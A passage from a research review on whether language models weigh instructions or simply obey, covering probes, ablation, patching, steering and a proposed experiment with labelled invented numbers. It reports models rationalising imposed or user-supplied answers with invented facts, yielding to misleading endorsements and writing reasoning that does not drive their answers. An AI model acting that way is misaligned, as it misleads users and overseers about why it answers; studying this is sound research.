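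The probes were less accurate about 5% of the way into the reasoning and almost perfect again by its end. The early prediction agreed with the final one more than 80% of the time. In the other cases, either the reasoning changed the decision or the early probe had misread it.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, asked a similar question about answers. They tested five instruction-trained models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The models judged whether a sentence contained an anachronism (such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima), whether an action was socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and whether a statement about the order of objects followed from a description.

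The probe used the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:". In separate tests on 50 correct answers per model and task, the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with three dots or with a version edited to imply the wrong answer. The accuracy column in the table gives the average across the five models, and the other columns give the range.

| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy gained by reasoning | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
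|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 1.2 points | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 points | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.808–0.961 | 9.4 points | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 9.7 points | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On the first two tasks, the probe could predict the model's final answer almost perfectly before the model had written a word. Qwen 2.5 7B got 13% of the anachronism questions wrong, and a probe with an AUROC of 1.000 must have predicted those mistakes too, so it wasn't just detecting the correct answer.

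The probes were weakest on logical deduction, so Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out those answers while writing. Their other results support this only in part. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the logic probe scored 0.690, yet none of the 50 answers changed when dots replaced the reasoning. The model could evidently reach those answers without the written reasoning, perhaps by computing them only when it had to answer. A low probe score at the colon is therefore not good evidence that the written reasoning determines the answer.

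A model's answer may change even when a probe can accurately predict it before the model writes any reasoning. On anachronisms, where probes could read the early answer most easily, every model changed more than half of its correct answers when given reasoning that pointed the other way. The model seems to have a preference before it writes, which later text can overturn.

### What an early probe reads

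As with the probes of Heo and colleagues, an early probe may be detecting features of the prompt that make a decision likely. Some prompts in the first tool benchmark may offer no tools, and a probe could do well on those by detecting the empty list. Esakkiraja and colleagues built the second benchmark from two collections, one of requests that no available tool fits and one of simple requests that an available tool does fit. Any difference in style between the collections would help the probe, as it may have helped the probes of Sahoo and colleagues. A classifier given only the words of the prompt would show how well such features predict the decision, but the tool study doesn't include one.

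*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) compares how well a text-only classifier and probes of a model's activations predict the model's decision. The model, Qwen3-8B, follows a conversation between several people and decides whether to speak or stay silent. The text-only classifier, which uses the words in the conversation and how distinctive they are, had an AUROC of 0.631. A probe of the activations just before the reasoning scored only slightly higher, at 0.664. Probes one quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning still scored only 0.64 to 0.68, but at the end of the reasoning they reached 0.976.

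This kind of probe can find an early decision when there is one. Mendi and Bent trained a second version of the model to give its decision immediately, without reasoning. At the end of the prompt, a probe of this version had an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text alone. The reasoning version therefore doesn't seem to have had the same kind of decision before it began reasoning.

The late rise may reflect only what the model has already written, since by the end of its reasoning it has often stated something close to its conclusion. The test also used only 196 short, reconstructed conversations. On full conversations, the early probes detected a modest signal beyond the text baseline, so Mendi and Bent limit their conclusion to the kind of prompt they tested.

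The prompt can also determine the decision before the model has computed it. When Mendi and Bent trained the model further with reinforcement learning, it wrote eight pieces of reasoning for each conversation. At their original settings, all eight earned the same reward in about 15 of every 16 groups of eight. When the reward depends only on whether the decision is correct, equal rewards mean that eight different texts ended in the same decision. (With 16 texts per conversation and a higher temperature, all the rewards matched in only about 3 of every 16 groups.) The model may have needed to write to reach its decision, even though almost anything it was likely to write would have led to the same one.

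To test whether the content of the reasoning matters, the researchers also cut it off halfway, which changed 27.7% of decisions. Some of these changes may come from the shortening itself, since the model almost always chooses to speak when it has no reasoning. Neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3% of decisions, about 13 points more. The first half of the reasoning therefore seems to contribute something to the decision, even though the probes can't yet detect the decision at that point. This is what one would expect if the text sets out considerations that the model later uses.

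Cox and colleagues think their probes detect general concepts such as "implausible" or "anachronistic", which determine the answer once the question is known. They don't claim to have found a signal that means "my answer is A". When the question is whether a sentence contains an anachronism, recognising one largely settles the answer, and there may be no separate decision left to make. But when an instruction conflicts with the model's own answer, recognising that Warsaw is the capital of Poland doesn't settle whether to say London as instructed, so a probe that detects the fact wouldn't necessarily predict the response.

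### Steering, and the reasons that follow

To test whether the early signal affects behaviour, Esakkiraja and colleagues built a steering vector by contrasting activations before tool calls with those before other responses. They added this vector to produce tool calls and subtracted it to prevent them. The table shows the share of 100 decisions that changed in each case when steering was strongest.

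| Model | Benchmark | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, without reasoning | When2Call | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, without reasoning | BFCL | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, with reasoning | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, with reasoning | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 7% to 79%, although the lowest figure at full strength is 11%. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions.

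In every comparison at full strength, steering changed more of Qwen's decisions with reasoning than without it. If the model had decided before it began reasoning, and the reasoning only reported the decision, steering should have changed about as many in both cases. Part of the effect may come from the vector influencing the reasoning, which then influenced the decision. But the researchers also kept adding the vector while the model wrote, so longer responses received more of it. Either way, the steering affected more than the model's state before the first word.

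Steering probably changed the closer decisions. In all eight combinations of model, benchmark and direction, the model had written more without steering on the decisions that flipped than on the others, though in one combination the difference was tiny. For example, Qwen had written an average of 420 tokens on the When2Call requests where steering produced a tool call, and 158 on those where it didn't. Models that weigh their options would show this pattern if they write more when a decision is close, but length is only a rough guide to how close a decision was.

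Two other language models compared the steered responses with the originals. They agreed on how to classify 58 of Qwen's new tool calls on When2Call, and they put 53 of these in a category for invented facts, default values or user intentions. In one case, a user asked Qwen to play the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Qwen originally explained that it couldn't play music, but with steering it reasoned that the user might mean the volume tool and set the volume to 100.

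Esakkiraja and colleagues describe the invented reasons as rationalisation, but their experiment made invention likely. Qwen had originally made no tool call on these requests, often because no tool fitted or a necessary detail was missing, so many of the new calls had to rely on made-up information. The invented reasons also came before the call, so they could have justified a decision already made, or the vector could have produced the decision through them.

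Cox and colleagues saw models invent facts in a similar way. When they steered a model toward answering "yes" to whether it was plausible that the footballer Lionel Messi had shot a free throw, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the reasoning stayed correct but the answer contradicted it. Gemma 2 2B wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. The researchers take such contradictions as evidence that the answer does not always depend on the written reasoning. But they also steered the answer tokens, and they acknowledge that this may have changed the answer directly.

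They also argue that the invented support shows intact reasoning being used to justify an imposed answer. This explanation fits some responses better than others. In a random sample of 200 steered responses, the judge model found 47 with invented support and 40 whose correct reasoning contradicted the answer. The most common result, found in 108 responses, was incoherent reasoning, with both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow.

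Cox and colleagues got different results with GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model that OpenAI trained to reason in writing. Early probes were considerably weaker on every task except anachronisms, where the AUROC still exceeded 0.9. Steering had a negligible effect on all four tasks. The researchers suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the text and depend more on what they have written. If so, results from small models without this training may be weak evidence of how reasoning models decide.

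But failed steering is weak evidence for that, because the method may not suit the network. GPT-OSS 20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks, and Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments for this reason. Their probes did predict its tool calls accurately before it wrote any reasoning. Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B also reason in writing, and steering changed many of their decisions. The difference may therefore come from the task or the architecture as much as from training a model to reason.

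### Reasoning that sides with the user

*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) tested whether writing out reasons helps a model keep its own answer under pressure. The test covered nine models, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o, and used 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two options. A line added to the question claimed that experts or a majority of people endorsed one option, but gave no reason why it was right. This is milder pressure than an order to answer B.

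The endorsement sometimes favoured the benchmark's answer and sometimes opposed it. Kim and Flanigan counted how often a misleading endorsement made a model abandon a correct answer (harmful compliance) and how often a helpful one made it correct a wrong answer (beneficial compliance). They varied the strength of the endorsement and the prompt, collecting 972,000 responses in all.

When endorsements were strong, asking the models to reason briefly before answering raised harmful compliance on moral questions from 37.1% to 50.7%, and beneficial compliance from 36.8% to 51.0%. On factual questions, harmful compliance rose from 31.8% to 47.4%. Writing out reasoning made the models follow endorsements more often, but it did not make them better at telling good endorsements from bad ones.

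One model accounts for much of the average rise in harmful compliance on moral questions. Compliance in Llama 3.2 1B rose from 11.5% to 90.7%, and without that model the average rise is about 5 points instead of 14. The paper reports a rise in seven of the nine models, but its figures show a rise in six. Compliance still rose a lot in two of the stronger models, from 13.1% to 34.1% in GPT-4o and from 10.4% to 31.3% in Llama 3.1 70B.

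Some of this rise may come from reasoning making the models' answers more erratic, rather than from compliance. Erratic answers to a two-option question would approach changing half the time, whichever option the endorsement favoured, so they can't explain a rate of 90.7%. Measuring how often the same answers change with reasoning but no endorsement would separate the two effects. Before any endorsement, the models' moral answers matched the benchmark only 50.3% of the time, no better than chance, so the models had no basis for favouring endorsements that agreed with it.

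Kim and Flanigan also had output probabilities for seven of the models, which help show whether confidence protects an answer when there is no written reasoning. When a model gave a correct factual answer a probability above 0.9, misleading endorsements overturned it 19.3% of the time, compared with an average of about 39% for all correct factual answers from the seven models. For moral answers, the figures were 41.2% and about 44%. This suggests that w is above zero on factual questions and much smaller on moral questions, although a single cut-off at 0.9 is a crude way to estimate it.

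To see how reasoning leads to compliance, researchers classified 500 pieces of reasoning from cases where a model gave in to a misleading endorsement. In 34.8% of the factual cases and 16.0% of the moral ones, the reasoning reached the correct answer but the model gave the endorsed one, so the text clearly didn't determine the answer. In 62.8% of the factual cases and 81.6% of the moral ones, the reasoning itself was flawed and supported the endorsed answer.

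Kim and Flanigan interpret these results as rationalisation rather than deliberation. The flawed cases don't settle that, because an endorsement could have distorted the reasoning, which then produced the wrong answer. The sample also includes only cases in which the model changed its answer, so it can't show how often written reasoning helped a model keep its answer. Directly instructing models to judge independently of other people's opinions reduced harmful compliance more than reasoning did, to 16.3% on moral questions. But it also cut beneficial compliance to 17.2%, so the models became less likely to change their answers in either direction.

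In one case, Lindsey and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning back to an answer that the user had supplied. The model was asked to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, which it could not do internally, and the user said that the answer seemed to be 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The features behind that step combined the user's 4 with the coming multiplication by 5, so the model had worked backwards to a value that would give 4. Without the hint, it still wrote a value for the cosine, but the researchers found no sign that it had calculated one. On a problem it could solve, the internal steps matched the written ones.

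This is more direct evidence than a judge's reading of the text, because it shows where a written number came from. But Claude had no answer of its own to this calculation, so d was close to zero and Claude had little to weigh against the user's suggestion. The case shows that a model can write reasoning to fit an answer it was given, but not that it would do so when it knew the answer was wrong.

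### Instructions that writing helps and harms

Some models can answer with or without written reasoning, so researchers can test what the reasoning changes. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran five sizes of Qwen3 in both modes on 541 prompts with rules that a program can check. Reasoning lowered the share of fully correct responses by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Between 10% and 20% of prompts went from pass to fail or from fail to pass, but the net drop was small because these changes partly offset each other.

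Compliance with rules that require counting or planning the whole response, such as writing a certain number of words, rose by 5.3 points. Compliance with rules about exact form, such as using no commas or only capital letters, fell by 8.5 points. Senthil Kumar chose these groups after seeing the Qwen results, but the same pattern appeared in four models from another family, Hunyuan. Part of the loss on exact form comes from changes in the length of the answer. Among pairs of answers with similar lengths, the loss was 1.6 to 2.3 points.

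Activation patching gave some evidence about when these differences arise. For each rule that a model followed in one mode and broke in the other, Senthil Kumar copied the prompt's activations from the successful run into the failed one, one component at a time, and had the model write a new response after each copy. Of the failures on exact form, 52% were repaired by at least one copy, compared with only 31% of those on counting and planning. Senthil Kumar suggests that success at counting and planning depends more on what the model computes while writing, which activations from the prompt can't supply.

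The two groups are not quite comparable, because the copying went in opposite directions. For exact form, the activations came from a run with reasoning switched off and may have fixed the response by making the model reason less. Measuring the length of the reasoning after each copy would help show whether this happened.

Discussing a rule in the reasoning barely predicted whether the model would follow it. The correlation between compliance and how closely the most relevant passage addressed the rule was about 0.02 for counting and planning rules and about −0.05 for rules about exact form. A model can evidently write about an instruction at length and still break it, much as the Llama model in Tan and colleagues' study used the vocabulary of abduction while deducing the answer. These rules, like the formatting instructions that Sun and colleagues studied, give the model no reason to refuse.

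### Weighing without writing

A model that settles on an answer before it writes may still have deliberated internally. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who worked at Anthropic on its closed model Claude, describe one way this could happen in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The idea of a global workspace comes from neuroscience. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that most processing in the brain is automatic, but there is a small part that a person can describe, hold in mind and reason with.

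*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes the finding as a set of reportable representations in a band of intermediate layers. The researchers call this set the J-space. A representation of France can help Claude recall the country's capital, currency or continent, depending on the task. When the researchers stopped Claude from using the J-space, it could still converse normally but lost more demanding abilities. Fluent speech and the recall of simple facts don't seem to depend on the J-space.

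This would separate flexible from automatic processing inside the network, without any written text. It would also change how to interpret an early probe, since a decision readable before the first word could come from silent weighing as easily as from a reflex. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on Claude itself. Dehaene and Naccache's commentary is not a fully independent check, since they exchanged questions with one of the Anthropic researchers while writing it, and the report changed partly in response.

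If recalling a fact is automatic but comparing reasons is not, Claude should still recall that Warsaw is the capital of Poland when it can't use the J-space. But it might no longer adjust how much such facts count, and so might treat a request for a wrong quiz answer the same way as a request for a wrong dose. If w normally differed between the two requests but no longer did when the J-space was blocked, that would be good evidence that the model had been weighing reasons there.

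## What probes, ablations and logits can prove, and a test that combines them

None of the methods described so far can show on its own whether a model weighs an instruction or simply obeys it. A probe may detect Warsaw in the activations of a model that answers London, even though nothing later in the network uses that information. Removing a component may leave the answer unchanged because other components compensate. Most of these problems have a known control, and combining the methods covers some of the remaining gaps.

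### What a probe can show

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain some information in a form that a simple classifier can read, but not that later layers use that information, or even that the model computed it.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to name a country's capital from the activations at the end of a prompt about that country. Those activations almost certainly encode the country's name. If Poland was among the training examples, the probe can learn to output "Warsaw" whenever it detects "Poland", even if the model never recalled Warsaw. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to catch this problem. Here, the researcher would assign each country a fixed, random city and train a second probe of the same kind to name it. The model's training didn't include these pairings, so the second probe can succeed only by memorising them. If it is as accurate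 as the first probe, the first probe's accuracy is poor evidence that the model recalled the capitals.

A text-only classifier, like the one Mendi and Bent used, is a similar check for cues in the prompt. Testing the probe on instructions it wasn't trained on shows whether it depends on the wording of a few prompts.

A probe can pass all these checks and still read something the model doesn't use. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained language models to read a series of moves and write the resulting state after each one. One bit of the state depended on the order of the moves. A probe could read this bit in every version of the model because the bit had just appeared in the text, so the probe couldn't show which versions computed with it.

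Shih and colleagues changed the bit inside the network and left the written text alone. In their main model, the predicted next state followed from the changed bit 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same complexity. When they kept the edit but changed the next move, the predicted state changed to match, which would not have happened if the edit only pushed the model toward one answer.

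How well a direction separates two groups can also be a poor predictor of its effect on the model. *Centered Ablation* (2026), which examines removing directions at the last layer, reports that, of the directions it tested, the one that best separated the groups was the least effective to remove. Balp-Straffon and colleagues' steering results suggested the same.

### When removing a component misleads

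Ablation tests whether the model needed a component on a particular set of prompts. It can understate a component's importance because the rest of the network may compensate, which is called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that removing one attention layer caused another to make up for part of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual attention heads. In their example, a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2 because the rest of the network makes up the other 0.3. In the models they tested, self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts. Sometimes removing a head that supported the correct token raised that token's logit.

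Some self-repair happens without any backup component. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor related to its length, so removing a head often shortens the stream and enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this could account for about 30% of self-repair. If r is the old normalisation factor divided by the new one, then:

change in logit = (r − 1) · original logit + r · change in the head's direct effect

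Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and r is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so the head's contribution seems more than a third smaller than it was. The margin between two answers' logits is a safer measure, because rescaling multiplies the whole margin and can't change which answer is ahead.

The result also depends on what replaces the component's output. Common choices are zero, the component's average output, and its output on an unrelated prompt. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats these as changes of different sizes. It argues that later components always respond in proportion to a change in their input, so compensation isn't a backup that switches on when something breaks. If so, moving a component's output a quarter, half and then all of the way to its replacement value should show how strongly later components respond. *Conditional Co-Ablation*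 (2026) instead removes the main group of components, then looks for weaker ones that have become important.

Self-repair could make a model seem to give a fixed response when it is weighing its confidence. If confidence reaches the output by two routes, one might compensate when a researcher removes the other. Compliance might then stay the same, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that confidence plays no part.

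Ablation can also overstate a component's importance. It may push activations outside their normal range and damage the model generally, so that the model fails to follow an instruction for reasons unrelated to the removed component. Testing the model on unrelated tasks helps rule this out. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, disabled the 0.1% of neurons most important for one task in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain, such as formal reasoning, but by only 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The pattern was similar whether they replaced the neurons' activations with average values or with zero. Ablating a confidence direction should likewise leave the model's grammar and its ability to follow simple formatting instructions largely intact.

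### Patching and dormant pathways

Patching copies part of the model's internal state from one run into another to test whether that part is enough to change the output. Researchers often copy only the component along one direction, which can create a mixed state that no ordinary prompt produces.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this can give a false result. For example, an activation might have two coordinates, where the first differs between prompts but has no effect later in the network, and the second can change the answer but is zero on both prompts. If the activation is (4, 0) on prompt A and (0, 0) on prompt B, copying A's whole activation into B gives (4, 0), which doesn't change the answer. But copying only the part along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 gives (2, 2). The second coordinate is now nonzero, so the answer may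 change, even though the network used neither coordinate to tell the prompts apart.

Makelov and colleagues call this activating a dormant pathway, and they found cases in real language models. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition would also reject some intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the cases in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

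In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that common interventions often push activations outside their natural distribution. This is harmless when later layers ignore the difference, but it can produce misleading results when the difference activates a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues point to experiments by Lindsey and colleagues that multiplied feature values by up to 15 as a case where activations may have moved far from normal.

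To measure the risk, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt. They then used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction in a model's activations so that replacing the value along it changes the answer as intended. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of the search's successes depended mainly on the planted pathways for three types of pathway. A fourth type was harder to exploit.

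Measuring how far an activation had moved from normal did not reliably detect these false successes. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures did worse than chance because the false successes were often closer to normal activations than the genuine successes were.

The results for unmodified models were more reassuring, with at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relying on neurons outside their normal range. But in models with planted pathways, checking for such neurons caught at most 2.6% of the false successes in which every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. When Liu and Chen barred the search from using the main directions that carried the signal in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on subject-verb agreement relied on neurons outside their range. Results from learned directions therefore seem to deserve more suspicion than results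 from copying a whole state.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose comparing the effect of changing a learned direction with the effect of replacing the whole input. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, changing the direction moved the answer to a question about a film review three times as far as replacing the whole input did. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. If one part has an effect of 3 and the whole has an effect of 1, the other parts must have a combined effect of −2. A large effect therefore doesn't mean that the learned direction isolates the concept. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of the whole input instead of to maximize its own effect, most of the excess disappeared.

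Minder and colleagues also found their switch in Llama through a search that rewarded changes in the answer. Copying the whole residual stream at the same layer and position would show whether their direction has a larger effect than the state it came from.

### How large a steering vector is

Successful steering shows that a direction can control behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the model normally uses that direction, because a large enough change in almost any direction can alter an answer. When Cox and colleagues steered models with random directions, equal in length to their probe's direction and perpendicular to it, the share of yes-or-no answers that flipped generally levelled off at about 50%, as guessing would produce. The probe's direction flipped more answers, and the gap was widest in the larger models, where random directions flipped few answers.

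Random vectors are the minimum control in a steering experiment. Shih and colleagues also tested other structured vectors of equal length. In a Llama model, only the vector for the intended task worked well, but a Qwen model responded to several of the others too. The successful vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change between prompts in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. They had little effect when reduced to the natural length. Shih and colleagues picked both cases because steering worked well there, so the results don't show how often steering requires such large changes.

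Kumaran and colleagues gave the length of their confidence vector as a share of the residual stream's length. Comparing the vector with the natural difference between a question the model is sure of and one it isn't would be more informative, because that difference may be much smaller.

The data used to compute the vector also matter, as the doubts about Gemma's abstention vector showed. A vector for testing obedience should come from questions without any instruction to give a particular answer.

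### When an edit changes how the model reads its reasoning

Another problem with editing written reasoning is that the model can react to the edit. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, a manuscript from Brown University, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B adding pairs of three-digit numbers. When they changed a number in one step of the written sum, the next result changed accordingly 39.3% of the time, on average across the steps they tested.

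For one step, the rate was only 21.1%. Kang and colleagues then forced the model to use attention patterns recorded from unedited runs on other problems, and the rate rose to 73.3%. It was 14.7% with patterns from edited runs, so freezing the attention can't alone have caused the rise. They conclude that the model normally relies on this step but shifts its attention elsewhere when the step looks wrong. If so, editing the reasoning would lead researchers to underestimate how much the model depends on it.

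Kang and colleagues see this as evidence that the intervention changes the mechanism under study. A single mechanism could also explain it, if that mechanism always attends to a step according to how well the step fits the earlier text. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* takes a similar view of self-repair. Under either explanation, 73.3% doesn't directly measure normal reliance, because the frozen patterns make the model read an error it would otherwise mostly ignore. The effect was also weaker in most other steps.

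*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) tests written reasoning by making small random changes to the numbers in a step and asking for an early answer, to separate steps that affect the answer from "decorative" ones. A useful step might look decorative if the model detects the altered number and stops relying on it. Leaving the reasoning unedited and asking for an answer at different points seems safer.

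### What each account predicts

The table shows what each method should find, using the terms of the margin equation. In that equation, m is the margin in favour of the instructed answer B, d is the model's original preference for its own answer A, and w is how much of d still counts. Gating here means partial gating.

| Method | Weighing | Gating | Fixed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | w is above 0 and stays steady as the instruction gets stronger | w falls as the instruction gets stronger | w is near 0 at every strength |
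| Probe for the own answer | A is readable through to the late layers | A is weaker than on the plain question | A is absent, or present without effect |
| Ablating a confidence direction | w falls if a separate confidence signal drives it | w may fall, but from a lower starting point | No change |
| Patching in the confidence value of a surer question | m shifts toward A | m shifts less under a stronger instruction | No change |
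| Steering toward high confidence | m shifts toward A by a similar amount at every strength | m shifts less under a stronger instruction | No change at natural sizes |
| Stopping written reasoning early | Dependence on d lasts until the text states a decision | Dependence on d weakens as the instruction takes effect | No dependence on d at any point |

The probe is the weakest test here, since A can be readable under all three accounts. The margin best separates the accounts, but it can't show whether an internal confidence signal causes the dependence.

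### An experiment that combines the methods

The experiment needs a model with open weights and about 1,000 four-option factual questions that the model answers correctly. Researchers would first ask each question without an instruction, in two phrasings and with the options in different orders. They would choose a wrong option as B and record d.

A high d can mean that the model is sure of A or that B is absurd. To separate these, let x be A's logit minus the average logit of the two remaining options, and let y be B's logit minus the same average. Then d = x − y, and the margin equation becomes:

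m = a − w_A·x + w_B·y

If the logits are 9 for A, 1 for B and an average of 3 for the others, x is 6, y is −2 and d is 8. A model that resists only absurd instructions would have w_B above 0 and w_A near 0. Confidence in A counts against the instruction only if w_A is above 0.

Next, researchers would add instructions of increasing strength, from "please answer B" to "you must answer B whatever you believe", and fit the equation separately for each. They would also include a neutral line, such as "answer the question below", for which w should be 1 because the line gives no reason to abandon A. If small changes in wording shift d at random and lower that estimate to 0.9, an estimate of 0.72 under an instruction should be corrected to about 0.72/0.9 = 0.8.

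Researchers would then use a probe trained on the plain questions to predict the position of the model's own answer while the model follows the instruction. The order of the options varies, so the probe can't succeed by memorising facts. The model's own answer is never B, so researchers should score the probe only on the other three options, where a random guess would be right one time in three.

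Researchers would build a confidence direction from the most and least confident answers, as in the abstention studies, but again using only plain questions. Both groups should have the same mix of topics and answer positions. The ablation would set the activations for every question to the same average value along this direction, much as Minder and colleagues set their switch by hand. This removes differences in confidence without pushing the activations far from normal. Setting a random direction to its average would be too weak a comparison, because activations vary little along most directions and so would barely change. The comparison should instead add random changes of the same length as the ablation's.

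They should also apply the ablation to the plain questions. If that also makes the preference for A the same on every plain question, the direction carries the preference itself and not just a signal of its strength.

Two more instructions would test whether the direction works like confidence: "answer B only if you are unsure of your own answer" and "answer B only if you are sure of your own answer". Steering toward high confidence should make B less likely under the first and more likely under the second. A vector that only favoured A would make B less likely under both. Shih and colleagues used the same logic when they changed the next move.

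### Worked results with invented numbers

The numbers in the next two tables are invented. w_A and w_B are assumed to be equal, so both are written as w. The first table gives the margin in favour of B on questions at three levels of d.

| Process | Instruction | d = 2 | d = 4 | d = 6 | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing | Mild | +2.4 | +0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Weighing | Firm | +6.4 | +4.8 | +3.2 | 0.8 |
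| Gating | Mild | +2.4 | +0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Gating | Firm | +3.6 | +3.2 | +2.8 | 0.2 |
| Fixed response | Mild | +3 | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| Fixed response | Firm | +6 | +6 | +6 | 0 |

All three processes produce answer B every time under the firm instruction with greedy decoding. Weighing and gating give identical margins under the mild instruction. These two processes differ only in what happens to w when the instruction gets stronger, so the experiment needs instructions of several strengths.

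A thousand questions should be enough to see this. If the margins scatter around the fitted line about as much as d varies between questions, the standard error of w is roughly 1/√1000, or 0.03, which is small enough to easily tell 0.8 from 0.2.

The second table adds the internal measurements under the firm instruction.

| Process | Probe accuracy for A | w before ablation | w after ablating confidence | w after a random change |
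|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing through a confidence signal | 85% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Weighing by simple addition | 85% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Partial gating | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 or less | 0.2 |
| Fixed response, A overridden | 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed response, A never computed | 33% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ablation is most useful for telling the first two rows apart. Under simple addition, removing the confidence signal leaves w unchanged. If w drops to 0.1 instead, the model's resistance depended on that signal, which is closer to what we ordinarily call weighing.

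### Repeating the test during written reasoning

For a reasoning model, researchers would stop its reasoning at several points, such as before it starts and after 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of its length, and measure the margin each time. They should do the same on questions without the instruction, since forcing an early answer may itself change the margin.

Once the text has stated a decision, the margins saturate, say at about +12 if it chose B and −12 if it chose A. Among the responses that chose B, the margin then no longer depends on d, so w appears to be 0, even though confidence may have affected which answer the text chose.

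To check, researchers can generate the reasoning 20 times for each question and count the final answers. In an invented example, the model answers B in 18 of 20 runs when d is 2 and in 6 of 20 when d is 6. The log-odds of B fall from ln(18/2) = 2.2 to ln(6/14) = −0.85, or about 0.76 for each unit of d. In that case, the model would be taking its confidence into account while writing, although this does not show in the final margins.

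If the dependence on d is present before the model writes the first word of its reasoning and stays the same throughout, the written reasoning probably adds little to the weighing. If the dependence appears only halfway through, the model may need the written reasoning to compare its own answer with the instruction. Researchers could test this by ablating the confidence direction only before the reasoning starts, or only after the halfway point.

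### Results that would remain ambiguous

If w stays at 0.8 after the ablation, simple addition is the most straightforward explanation. But the researchers may have found the wrong direction, or other components may have compensated for its loss. Removing the direction in steps and then looking for newly important components would help, though it couldn't rule out a confidence signal spread across many directions.

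A fall in w after the ablation would also need to be interpreted carefully if performance on unrelated tasks fell too, because the model might simply have become worse at recalling facts or reading the instruction.

If w is near 0 and the probe can still read A, the network has probably recalled its own answer, but the probe can't show whether later components cancel that answer or never use it. Direct logit attribution at several levels of d could distinguish these two cases.

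If the model switches from one answer to the other when its confidence crosses a threshold, fitting one line to all the questions would give a misleading w. Plotting the margin for each question would show whether the margins fall into two groups, provided the test includes questions on both sides of the threshold.

Clear evidence of a confidence signal wouldn't establish deliberation in the stronger sense, where the weight changes for good reasons. To test for that, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with requests that differ in purpose, such as those for the wrong quiz answer and the wrong dose.

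### Why outsiders can't run it on closed models

The probes, ablations and steering all require access to activations, which the developers of closed models don't normally give outsiders. If the interface returns only text, outsiders have to estimate the margin from repeated answers.

That becomes impractical when the instruction is strong. At temperature 1, the model answers A about 0.67% of the time at a margin of 5 and about 0.09% of the time at a margin of 7. Getting even ten A's at a margin of 7 would take around 11,000 runs of a single question. Researchers could use milder instructions that bring the margin close to zero, where a hundred runs per question would be informative. But they could then estimate w only for mild instructions, where weighing and gating are indistinguishable in the invented example.

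Outsiders can run the margin part of the test if an interface returns log-probabilities for both A and B. With closed reasoning models, they also need to stop the reasoning partway and ask for an answer, and many services either don't allow this or show only a summary of the reasoning. A developer could run the whole experiment on its own model, but outsiders would have to rely on the results it chose to publish.
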